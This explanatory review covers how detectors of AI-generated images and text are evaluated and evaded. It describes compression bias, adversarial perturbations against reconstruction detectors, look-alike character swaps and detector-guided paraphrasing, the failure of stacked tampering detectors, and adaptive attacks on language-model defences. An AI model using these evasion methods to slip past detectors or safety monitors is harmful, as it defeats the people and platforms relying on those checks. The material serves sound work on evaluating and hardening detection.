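They average the shift in the detector's score separately for real and generated pictures. Suppose a detector gives real pictures an average score of 0.1 and generated ones 0.9. If compression destroys the traces, both averages move towards the middle, say to 0.45 and 0.55. The shifts are +0.35 and −0.35, which add up to zero. The detector is not biased towards either answer, but it can no longer separate the two kinds of picture, and changing the threshold would not help much.

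A biased detector might give photographs an average score of 0.4 and fakes 0.9, which compression lowers to 0 and 0.3. The shifts, −0.4 and −0.6, add up to −1. A threshold of about 0.15 can still separate compressed photographs from compressed fakes. But no threshold works for a mixture of compressed and uncompressed pictures, because uncompressed photographs score higher on average (0.4) than compressed fakes (0.3).

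Ricker and colleagues summarise the bias in one number. At each level of compression they add the two average shifts and ignore the sign of the result, then they average over all the levels. The number runs from 0 to 2. To test it, they trained three versions of a detector that differed only in how the training pictures had been compressed:

| Compressed training pictures | Shift, real pictures | Shift, generated pictures | Overall bias |
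|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, at random levels | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Real only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Generated only | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

The usual robustness test compresses real and generated pictures equally and measures accuracy. The second and third detectors would score similarly on it, although their biases are opposite. An evader would compress only the generated pictures, which helps against the second detector but backfires against the third.

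They then tested six published detectors. Under JPEG compression, five had an overall bias between 0.075 and 0.275, but the sixth, AIDE, had a bias of 1.074. Compression lowered AIDE's scores for real pictures by 0.547 on average. Scores can't fall below zero, so the uncompressed real pictures must have averaged at least 0.547, which is on the "generated" side of the usual 0.5 threshold. Compression corrected many of the errors on real pictures, and AIDE's average accuracy on this set of pictures rose, so a test that reported only accuracy would have made AIDE look robust.

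Each of the six detectors was biased under at least one transformation. Enlarging an image raised the scores of three detectors, and removing the colour caused two to classify many generated images as real. All six were sensitive to rotation, as ordinary image classifiers are.

### How much compression costs

*Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five detectors on pictures from 20 sources, saved at different JPEG qualities. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on real and on generated pictures, so guessing gives 50%.

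| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 64.7% |

CuRe and GAPL have almost the same error rate at quality 100, but at quality 30 GAPL misclassifies about 25% of pictures and CuRe fewer than 10%. CuRe's own developers ran this comparison with the published versions of GAPL, DDA and DRCT, so the detectors did not all have the same training data.

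CuRe is trained on blends of a real and a generated picture, and learns to estimate how much of each blend is generated. Its developers also saved the generated training pictures as JPEGs to match the real ones. This matching can't fully explain CuRe's steadiness, because the idea came from DDA, which lost more than 14 points.

Pictures that circulate online often go through several rounds of processing. On RealChain, a test set that includes pictures degraded in several ways, the detector CuRe had a balanced accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 67.9% for the next best detector.

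In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 1.43 million real and generated pictures. They based each prompt on a description of a real photograph, so that detectors could not succeed by recognising typical AI subjects. For the hardest part, called Expert, they chose real and generated pictures that were similar in content and quality. They then applied one to five transformations to each picture from a set of 35, including blur, repeated compression and compression by neural networks.

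They report AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen generated picture scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares three detectors before and after retraining on REALIS, and includes results on GenImage, an older test set:

| Detector | GenImage | Expert | Expert, processed |
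|---|---|---|---|
| RINE, as published | 0.973 | 0.547 | 0.443 |
| RINE, retrained | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.634 |
| SPAI, as published | 0.854 | 0.737 | 0.541 |
| SPAI, retrained | 0.847 | 0.827 | 0.594 |
| UFD, as published | 0.801 | 0.440 | 0.422 |
| UFD, retrained | 0.712 | 0.823 | 0.752 |

The detector RINE was almost perfect on GenImage but worse than guessing on the processed Expert images. The best published detector of this kind scored only 0.550 on those images, and retrained UFD was the best overall. The transformations include a few adversarial attacks, so ordinary handling would have a smaller effect than these results suggest.

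General-purpose vision-language models did somewhat better than the published detectors. The best, Gemma-4 31B, reached 0.622 on the processed pictures without any special training. But these models tended to label processed pictures as generated, so they caught more fakes and wrongly flagged more photographs. Specialised detectors generally missed more generated pictures and flagged more real ones. Repeated compression mainly caused the first error, while compression by a neural network mainly caused the second.

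A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most fakes at its default threshold. On pictures from one generator, a retrained detector called DMID had an AUROC of about 0.92 but caught only 35% of the fakes.

### Detectors that rebuild the picture

Some detectors need no training. They use the autoencoder that many image generators include, which compresses a picture into a short numerical description and then rebuilds the picture from it. A generated picture comes out of the autoencoder's second half, so the same autoencoder can rebuild it accurately, but it usually rebuilds a photograph less well. The detector computes d(x, AE(x)), the distance between a picture x and its rebuilt version AE(x), and flags the picture if the distance is small.

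An attacker can evade a reconstruction-based detector just by making a generated picture harder to rebuild. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) did this with two attacks in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. One pushes the picture's numerical description as far as possible from its original value, and the other directly increases the distance between the picture and its rebuilt version. Although the attacks changed no colour value by more than 3/255 or 4/255, AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below for all three detectors tested.

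The attacker never has to query the detector, because the autoencoders of open generators are public and attacks computed on one autoencoder also worked when the detector used another. Stateful defences therefore have no attack queries to analyse. Light JPEG compression weakened the attack a little, but heavier compression also made unaltered fakes harder to detect.

These experiments used only 300 generated and 100 real pictures. The attack may work less well on pictures from commercial generators whose autoencoders are secret. The RDD detector also has an optional second score, based on how well the image generator can remove noise from the picture's description. This score became more useful as the changes grew larger, because larger changes made the picture less like the generator's output. It helped considerably against the first attack but much less against the second.

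### Word statistics and trained classifiers

Language models tend to write text that other language models can easily predict. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A perplexity of 9 means that a model predicting the text is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely words or word pieces at each step. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used one model to measure the perplexity of texts from several sources. Human texts averaged 9.1, GPT-4's 5.0 and ChatGPT's 3.4. But texts from MPT-30B, a model without chat training, averaged 14.0, so a simple rule that flags predictable text would miss many of them.

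Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars refine this idea. Binoculars divides the perplexity by a measure of how unpredictable one model's output is to another, so that an unusual topic alone does not make a text look human. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Companies seldom reveal how their commercial detectors work.

The RAID benchmark contains more than six million texts from 11 models in eight genres, such as news, recipes and poetry. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then measured how much unaltered machine text it caught:

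| Detector | Type | GPT-4 | MPT-30B, no chat training | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | Commercial | 89.9% | 58.1% | 85.0% |
| Binoculars | Word statistics | 91.9% | 45.2% | 79.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Word statistics | 73.9% | 45.3% | 73.6% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 76.0% | 58.0% | 70.9% |
| GPTZero | Commercial | 97.1% | 24.8% | 66.5% |

A language model's ordinary settings can hide its text from detectors without any rewording. Many open models have a repetition penalty, which makes them less likely to reuse words. Turning it on lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points. The detector Binoculars detected all of GPT-4's news articles when the model always chose the most likely word. It detected only 0.1% of Mistral's news articles when that model chose words at random according to their probabilities and the repetition penalty was on.

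### Look-alike characters and rewording

RAID also includes 11 attacks that need no queries, such as misspelling words, swapping in synonyms or paraphrasing the text. One attack replaces letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet. A language model processes text in chunks of letters, and the foreign letters break familiar chunks into rare ones, which makes the text seem far less predictable. In tests on RAID by *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), this change made Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT miss 97.9% of machine texts. The paper's own detector, which compares a text with a shuffled copy of itself, missed 0.6%.

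Trained classifiers have the same weakness. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a detector based on the language model RoBERTa performed well on paraphrased text, but replacing letters with look-alikes cut its detection rate from 100% to 59%. Defenders can largely prevent this attack by converting the letters back before scoring the text.

They can't undo a paraphrase in the same way, because the result is normal text. Its effect depends on the paraphraser. Plain paraphrasing can even make a text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to catch, according to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), whereas a paraphraser guided by a detector's scores can evade robust detectors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) cites a paraphraser trained specifically for evasion. Detectors set to flag 1% of human texts flagged, on average, only 0.1% of its output.

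Commercial rewording services can also evade detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested one on 2,568 texts. On the texts from 2023 to 2025, average scores from the commercial detector Pangram fell to between 0.03 and 0.04. The rank correlation between Pangram's scores and GPTZero's also fell, from 0.74 to 0.19, so checking reworded text with a second detector is of little use. In a test of 49 reworded samples, *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025) found accuracies of 52% for GPTZero, 58% for QuillBot and 71% for CopyLeaks.

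A company that runs a language model can also watermark its text, by making the model favour certain words according to a secret rule, or store everything the model writes and search those records for similar text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection of watermarked text fell from 99.8% to 80.7% or 54.6% after one paraphrase, depending on the paraphraser, and below 20% after five rounds. The search was almost as accurate after one paraphrase, but its accuracy dropped below about 60% after five. Human judges gave 70% of one paraphraser's texts a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving the content, so some of the texts that evaded detection had probably lost part of their meaning.

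### Errors on human writers

A false positive can lead a school to accuse an honest student of cheating. Operators can reduce this risk much further with some detectors than with others. In Dugan and colleagues' tests, no threshold brought ZeroGPT's false-positive rate below 16.9%. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only one of four detectors could still detect machine text when false positives were capped at 0.5%.

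A threshold chosen for one kind of human writing may not suit another. The detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) wrongly flagged 0.66% and 1.57% of human texts in two standard tests. The rate was 25% on news articles and 64% to 71% in two of three tests on short documents. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* adds that templates and length requirements change how people write, even though they aren't trying to deceive a detector.

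Light editing by a language model has a similar effect. *Attacking Only Half the Data* cites a test in which such editing raised the share of human texts flagged by GLTR, an older detector based on word statistics, from 6.8% to 40.9%. The paper argues that robustness tests should alter human texts as well as machine ones, because otherwise a detector that flags all edited text will seem robust to editing. BIAS-ID exposes the same flaw in tests of image detectors.

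It is also unclear whether a detector should flag human text that a model has rewritten. *Humanized but Still True?* reports results from ARB, a benchmark with several versions of the same source texts. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars flagged 91% to 94% of text written directly by a language model, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. A school that forbids all AI help would count the unflagged rewrites as misses, while one that allows help with style might want them to pass.

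Current commercial detectors can classify unedited text very accurately. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, and neither made an error. But with only 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The human texts came from RAID, a public dataset, so the detectors may have been trained on some of them.

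The two products agree less often on published writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran both on 1,000 newspaper articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, GPTZero labelled 108 as human. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled as human, GPTZero labelled 10 as AI-generated or mixed. For each of these 118 articles, at least one product was wrong, but nobody knows which.

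Someone could also cause a false accusation deliberately. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a language model to paraphrase a student's own essay. The model's operator stores the paraphrase, and a later search finds that the student's essay closely matches text the model wrote. This worked every time in their experiments.

### Whether text detection can be reliable

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection must get harder as language models write more like people. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

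The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Calculating the area under this limit for all false-positive rates gives their bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. To catch 90% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate, TV must be at least 0.89.

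The bound holds for any detector and any two distributions, but the prediction that detection will get harder also depends on TV shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found this pattern in artificial data and in estimates for GPT-2 models of different sizes, but they acknowledge that measuring TV for real text is extremely difficult. A watermark can keep TV high however well a model writes, at least until someone paraphrases the text.

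Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one text to judge. Suppose the only difference between human and machine writing is a turn of phrase that appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones, so TV is 0.2. A detector can examine several texts from one source and flag the source if more than half contain the phrase:

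| Texts from the source | Machine sources caught | Human sources flagged | TV for the whole collection | Upper limit on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | Over 0.99 |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that TV for the collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows, provided that the two distributions differ at all. If δ is the TV for a single text, the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of A grows in proportion to:

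(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − A))

If a better model or paraphraser halves δ, the detector therefore needs about four times as many texts.

The proof assumes that all the texts come from the same source and are independent, and that the detector has the exact probabilities of a human and of the machine producing each text. No real detector has these probabilities. Sentences in one essay share a topic and a style, so adding sentences to an essay helps detection less than adding the same number of unrelated ones would. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to dependent samples, but detection then needs more of them. The theorem also doesn't cover an essay that a student has half written and half generated.

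In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still did better on longer texts. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, also calls the original conclusion too pessimistic because it doesn't account for the length and number of texts.

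The two theorems are compatible, because the first also applies to a whole collection if TV is measured for the collection. They best describe different situations, since a platform that suspects an account is a bot may have hundreds of its posts, while a teacher may have only one short essay from a student.

Test results also give a lower limit on TV, since a detection rate can't exceed the false-positive rate by more than TV. On ARB, detectors caught at least 91% of directly generated text at a 1% false-positive rate, so human writing and unedited machine writing were still far apart, with a TV of at least about 0.90. For human texts rewritten by a model, the same calculation gives a lower limit of only 0.14 to 0.30. The true TV could be much larger, in which case a better detector could catch more of these rewritten texts.

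## Testing a defence that relies on detection

Detectors of generated text can classify unedited text almost perfectly and still miss most generated text after it has been paraphrased well. One response is to add a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. The system then refuses any input that looks like an adversarial example, or sends it to a person.

Detecting that a picture of a dog has been altered seems easier than classifying the altered picture correctly, because a detector doesn't need to identify the dog. Many researchers turned to detection in 2016 and 2017, after most attempts to make neural networks label adversarial examples correctly had failed.

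### Ten detectors that failed

A classifier with a tampering detector attached is still a classifier, with "rejected" as an additional label. An attacker needs an input that gets neither the correct label nor "rejected", and can search for one in the same way as on any other classifier.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, wrote this down as a formula. Let Zᵢ(x) be the classifier's score for label i, and let D(x) be the detector's score, which is above zero if the detector considers x adversarial. The combined system keeps the ordinary scores and gives the extra label this one:

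Z_rejected(x) = (D(x) + 1) × (the largest Zᵢ(x))

The label with the highest score wins. Suppose "truck" leads with a score of 8. If D(x) is 0.5, the extra label scores 12 and the system rejects the picture. If D(x) is −0.5, the extra label scores 4 and the system outputs "truck". Because rejection is another label, an attack designed for ordinary classifiers can run directly on the combined system.

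Carlini and Wagner's "Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (2017) tests ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Some of the simulated attackers did not know there was a detector, others knew how it had been trained but not its weights, and the strongest knew everything about both the classifier and the detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even when the attacker didn't know about them, because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector had caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack it caught 81%, and it wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

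None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew everything. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. To evade the detector that had caught 99%, the attacker had to increase the average Euclidean change from 0.169 to 0.227. A change of 0.227 is about the same as moving every colour value in an image by the smallest step the file allows.

Not knowing the defender's weights hindered the attacker only slightly. In one test, the attacker trained a substitute system on half of the data while the defender used the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with or without the detector, and the detector made the necessary change to the input only 4% larger.

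Some of the detectors relied on a quirk of the data. One separated adversarial digits from real ones using a statistical pattern that came from the edges of the pictures, which are nearly always black in MNIST but had faint marks after an attack. The photographs did not have this pattern. Another detector flagged pictures whose internal representation was unusual for their label, but for 80% of the photographs the adversarial version looked more typical than the original.

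The best of the ten detectors ran the network many times with random parts switched off, and flagged a picture if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, and would have seemed a fairly good defence if testing had stopped there. They then changed the quantity that the attack minimised, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On the photographs, the change to each picture had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but it was still imperceptible.

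### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a reason to doubt detection that applies beyond these ten detectors, which may just have been poor ones. It shows how to build a robust classifier out of any robust detector.

The theorem concerns a classifier that can reject inputs. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels the unaltered x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. A classifier that cannot reject must label x and all of these altered versions correctly to be robust.

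Suppose someone has a detector that is robust at distance ε. The new classifier handles a picture x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector returns a label, the classifier returns the same label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts.
3. It returns the detector's label for that picture. If there is no such picture, it guesses.

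This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. If the attacker moved the original picture x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂, then x lies within the search range. The detector accepts x, so the search always finds an accepted picture. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and therefore at most ε from x. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the label of the picture found is correct.

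Suppose pictures lie along a line, with a photograph of a dog at 0, and let ε be 4. The detector labels pictures up to 1 "dog", rejects those from 1 to 4.5, and labels those beyond 4.5 "cat". An attacker moves the photograph to 2, where the detector rejects it. The search covers the range from 0 to 4, where the detector accepts only the pictures up to 1, all labelled "dog". If the attacker had moved the photograph to 3, the search would have covered 1 to 5 and might have returned a "cat".

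Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. One or two wrong digits produce a mixture such as 010, so the receiver knows something went wrong. Taking the majority digit corrects one wrong digit but not two. The code detects two errors and corrects one, which is the same factor of two.

The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any picture within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. The detector also rejects unaltered pictures near the decision boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered pictures falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

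Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two and the computing time. The classifier's search would take far too long to run in practice. If ε is 8/255, it allows nine possible values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, so the number of combinations has more than 2,900 digits.

### A check on claims that look too good

Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether a published result is plausible. If a detector's reported accuracy implies a classifier far better than any that exists, the report is probably wrong. Here are four of the claims Tramèr examined, next to the best classifiers of the time:

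| Data and permitted change | Accuracy the detector's results imply | Best classifier at half that change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance of 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 for each value | At least 96% | 85% |
| ImageNet, 10/255 for each value | At least 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 for each value | At least 66% | 79% |

Only the claim in the bottom row is modest enough to be believable. Tramèr checked 14 detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier much better than the best known, a breakthrough that none of their developers had claimed. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors. Most of the original tests had used a fixed set of attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

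One developer tested a detector with adaptive attacks that could change images of handwritten digits by a Euclidean distance of up to 8.9. That limit is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace a 3 with a 5. The detector still appeared to miss at most 5% of the attacks, at a false-positive rate of up to 20%, so the attack must have been too weak to take full advantage of the permitted change.

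The robustness of defences with a mathematical guarantee can't be overstated in this way, and their results closely match the theorem. One detector was provably robust to perturbations of up to 8/255 on 37% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and one classifier was provably robust to perturbations of up to 4/255 on 39%.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof shows that anyone who achieves robust detection has also solved a problem on which progress has been slow, but it does not show that robust detection is impossible.

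An impractically slow classifier might also be much easier to build than a fast one, so some of the surprising claims could be true. Tramèr doubts this, because too little training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than too little computing power does, and the construction needs no data beyond what the detector used. But his doubt is a judgement about current methods, and the proof does not depend on it.

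The factor of two can be valuable in itself. A system that can refuse doubtful pictures may withstand changes of 8/255 where a plain classifier withstands only 4/255. That helps an operator who can tolerate refusals, such as a bank that can ask a customer to visit a branch.

The proof also works only if the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third. A sticker placed on a picture is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't satisfy the inequality. Many valid transformations of a program have no natural distance.

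The theorem concerns systems that assess one input at a time, so it does not apply to stateful defences. But Ali, Azad and colleagues found shared weaknesses in several stateful defences that were claimed to be 100% robust.

Spam filters and malware detectors don't need the theorem, because they are classifiers from the start.

### Why stacked detectors share their mistakes

If one detector isn't good enough, an operator can use several and refuse anything that any of them flags. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power, where operators use reliable equipment but also have surveillance and emergency plans in case it fails.

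Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of bad inputs. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same input only 1% of the time. In general, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) sets out, the share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When both rates are 10%, the formula becomes 1% + ρ × 9%:

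| Correlation between misses | Bad inputs that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the extra detector still removes nearly half of the misses, but an operator who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining misses by a factor of more than five. The extra detector can also increase false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of acceptable inputs, the pair can wrongly flag up to 2%.

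Some correlation between detectors' errors is likely even without an attacker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. People with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard parts of a problem. Language models also make similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated. In one test, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying detectors from two vendors may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

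*SAGE* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single cause disables every detector at once. Suppose heavy compression does this, 3% of bad pictures are heavily compressed, and each detector independently misses 10% of the rest. Together, two detectors then miss at most about 4% of all bad pictures and four miss about 3.01%, but adding more detectors cannot guarantee a miss rate below 3%.

An attacker makes this much worse, because once they notice the weakness, they can raise the share of compressed pictures from 3% to 100%. For the same reason, the operator can't learn much about deliberate evasion from a correlation measured on ordinary bad inputs. Even if only 1% of those inputs get past both detectors, the attacker will look for inputs in that 1%.

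*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tests such a defence most directly. It combined three tampering detectors that different groups had developed separately, and rejected any CIFAR-10 picture that at least one of them flagged. An attacker with full knowledge needed an average Euclidean change of 0.11 without any detector and 0.18 with all three, which is still invisible.

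They also made adversarial examples for one detector at a time and tried them on the other two. The detectors are labelled here by what they examine:

| Examples made to fool | Also fooled the pixel detector | Also fooled the inner-layer detector | Also fooled the final-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | – |

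Examples made to evade either of the first two detectors nearly always got past the final-layer detector too, so adding it gave almost no extra protection. Examples made to evade the final-layer detector got past the other two much less often. Even the lowest rate, 18%, is high given that the attacker did not target that detector.

Designing a defence's parts to complement each other helped only a little. One system combined a step that removes small changes to many pixels with a step that removes large changes to a few. On handwritten digits, the attacker needed changes 23% larger to beat the combination than to beat the stronger step alone.

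All of this assumed that the attacker knew every detector in the stack. An outsider who sees only a refusal can't tell which detector caused it, and so has less information to guide the search. How much this helps the defender of a real system is still poorly known. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) identifies the closest earlier measurement, which tested seven layers around one language model against one adaptive attacker.

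### When almost every input is acceptable

When bad inputs are rare, most flags are false alarms, and evasion makes this worse. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads a day, of which 0.1% are bad. Its detector catches 95% of the bad uploads and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones. Then people learn to evade it, and it catches only 40%:

| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
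| Bad uploads caught | 950 | 400 |
| Bad uploads missed | 50 | 600 |
| Acceptable uploads flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Total flags | 10,940 | 10,390 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.7% | 3.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 98.9% |

Before the evasion, more than 90% of flags are mistakes. If the platform has people review the flagged uploads, they check about 12 for each bad one they find. After the evasion, they check 26, although the detector's false-positive rate has not changed.

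The number of missed uploads rises twelvefold, but the operator's usual figures change little. Total flags fall by 5%, which is easy to overlook if the number of uploads varies from day to day. Accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, which is higher than the detector's best accuracy.

The operator could lower the threshold to catch the evasive uploads. If restoring the 95% detection rate means flagging 10% of acceptable uploads, the platform would get about 100,000 false alarms a day. Few platforms could check that many by hand, and closing accounts automatically would punish far more honest users than dishonest ones.

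### What a test has to report

Defences claimed to be robust often fail under proper testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences for language models. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

A reader can judge a detector only if the test report includes the following:

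- The attacker's access and budget. The report should state whether the attacker sees weights, scores or only labels, and how many queries, accounts and hours of work the attack may use. A detector that survives 100 queries may not survive 1,000.
- Results from adaptive attacks. The tester should know how the defence works and try to defeat it in particular. Carlini and Wagner ask developers to show that even an attacker with full knowledge fails, since secrecy gave their ten detectors so little protection.
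- Results from several types of attack, including score-based, label-only and transfer attacks.
- A baseline of simple transformations, such as a few rotations, a round of compression or an ordinary paraphrase. These take minutes to run, and a detector that fails them does not need a more elaborate test.
- A check that the altered inputs are still valid.
- The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest at least the rate at 1%, and preferably the whole curve.
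- Total queries and flagged queries, as separate figures.

The validity check can involve the intended victims. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed participants phishing pages altered to evade a detector. Most of the altered pages still deceived them, but they noticed the ones with added spelling mistakes more often. A test that counted every evasion equally would overstate the danger from the pages with spelling mistakes.

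For the platform with a million uploads, a false-positive rate of 1% is too high, and the test should use 0.1% or less. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs to run about 3,000 acceptable inputs through the detector without a false alarm.

The results then need careful reading. Suppose a picture detector, with its false-positive rate fixed at 1%, gives these invented figures:

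| Attack | Queries allowed per picture | Bad pictures still caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 95% |
| One random rotation | 1 | 88% |
| Best of ten rotations | 10 | 70% |
| Transfer from a substitute model | 1 | 55% |
| Search using only labels | 1,000 | 40% |

The average over the four attacks is 63%, but attackers don't choose their methods at random. The detector's robustness within this budget is at most 40%. It could be lower, because some pictures that survive the label-only search may not survive the substitute-model attack. To find out, the tester has to count the pictures that survive all four attacks.

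The number of flagged queries can change which row is relevant to a given attacker. If the label-only search draws 200 flags for each picture and the platform closes accounts after ten, an attacker with few accounts can't use it. For that attacker, the transfer attack's 55% is the more realistic figure. Someone who can buy accounts for a few cents each may still prefer the search.

Carlini and Wagner also ask developers to test on more than one dataset, because several of the ten detectors worked on digits but failed on photographs. They ask developers to publish their code too. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, even after a request, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them before testing them.

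A good result from such a test still shows only that these testers, with this budget, did not break the detector.

### The case for imperfect detectors

Some security researchers think tests of this kind are too strict. Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers expect a defence to be almost perfect against any future attacker, while accepting attacks that rest on generous assumptions.

Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 attack on a hospital's detector of improper access to patient records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, hides one improper request among many others, chosen so that the detector flags none of them. The attacker needs the detector's weights and a good knowledge of who else has been opening records. Even the version with partial knowledge assumes that the attacker knows of about 30% of the week's requests, or some 24,700. They estimate that a doctor who sees 20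 patients a day would know of about 140. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could probably bypass the detector altogether.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a neural network to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the network could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to decide. The great majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

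Real systems also surround the classifier with other obstacles. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The early layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. The system's response depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not learn which message failed or why. This would make it hard to carry out an attack that needs hundreds of clear answers.

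Researchers also tend to leave out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal paid by results might well prefer the quicker method.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude from this that a defence can be worth having even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are the most common. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, although they found that adding more detectors did not solve the underlying problem.

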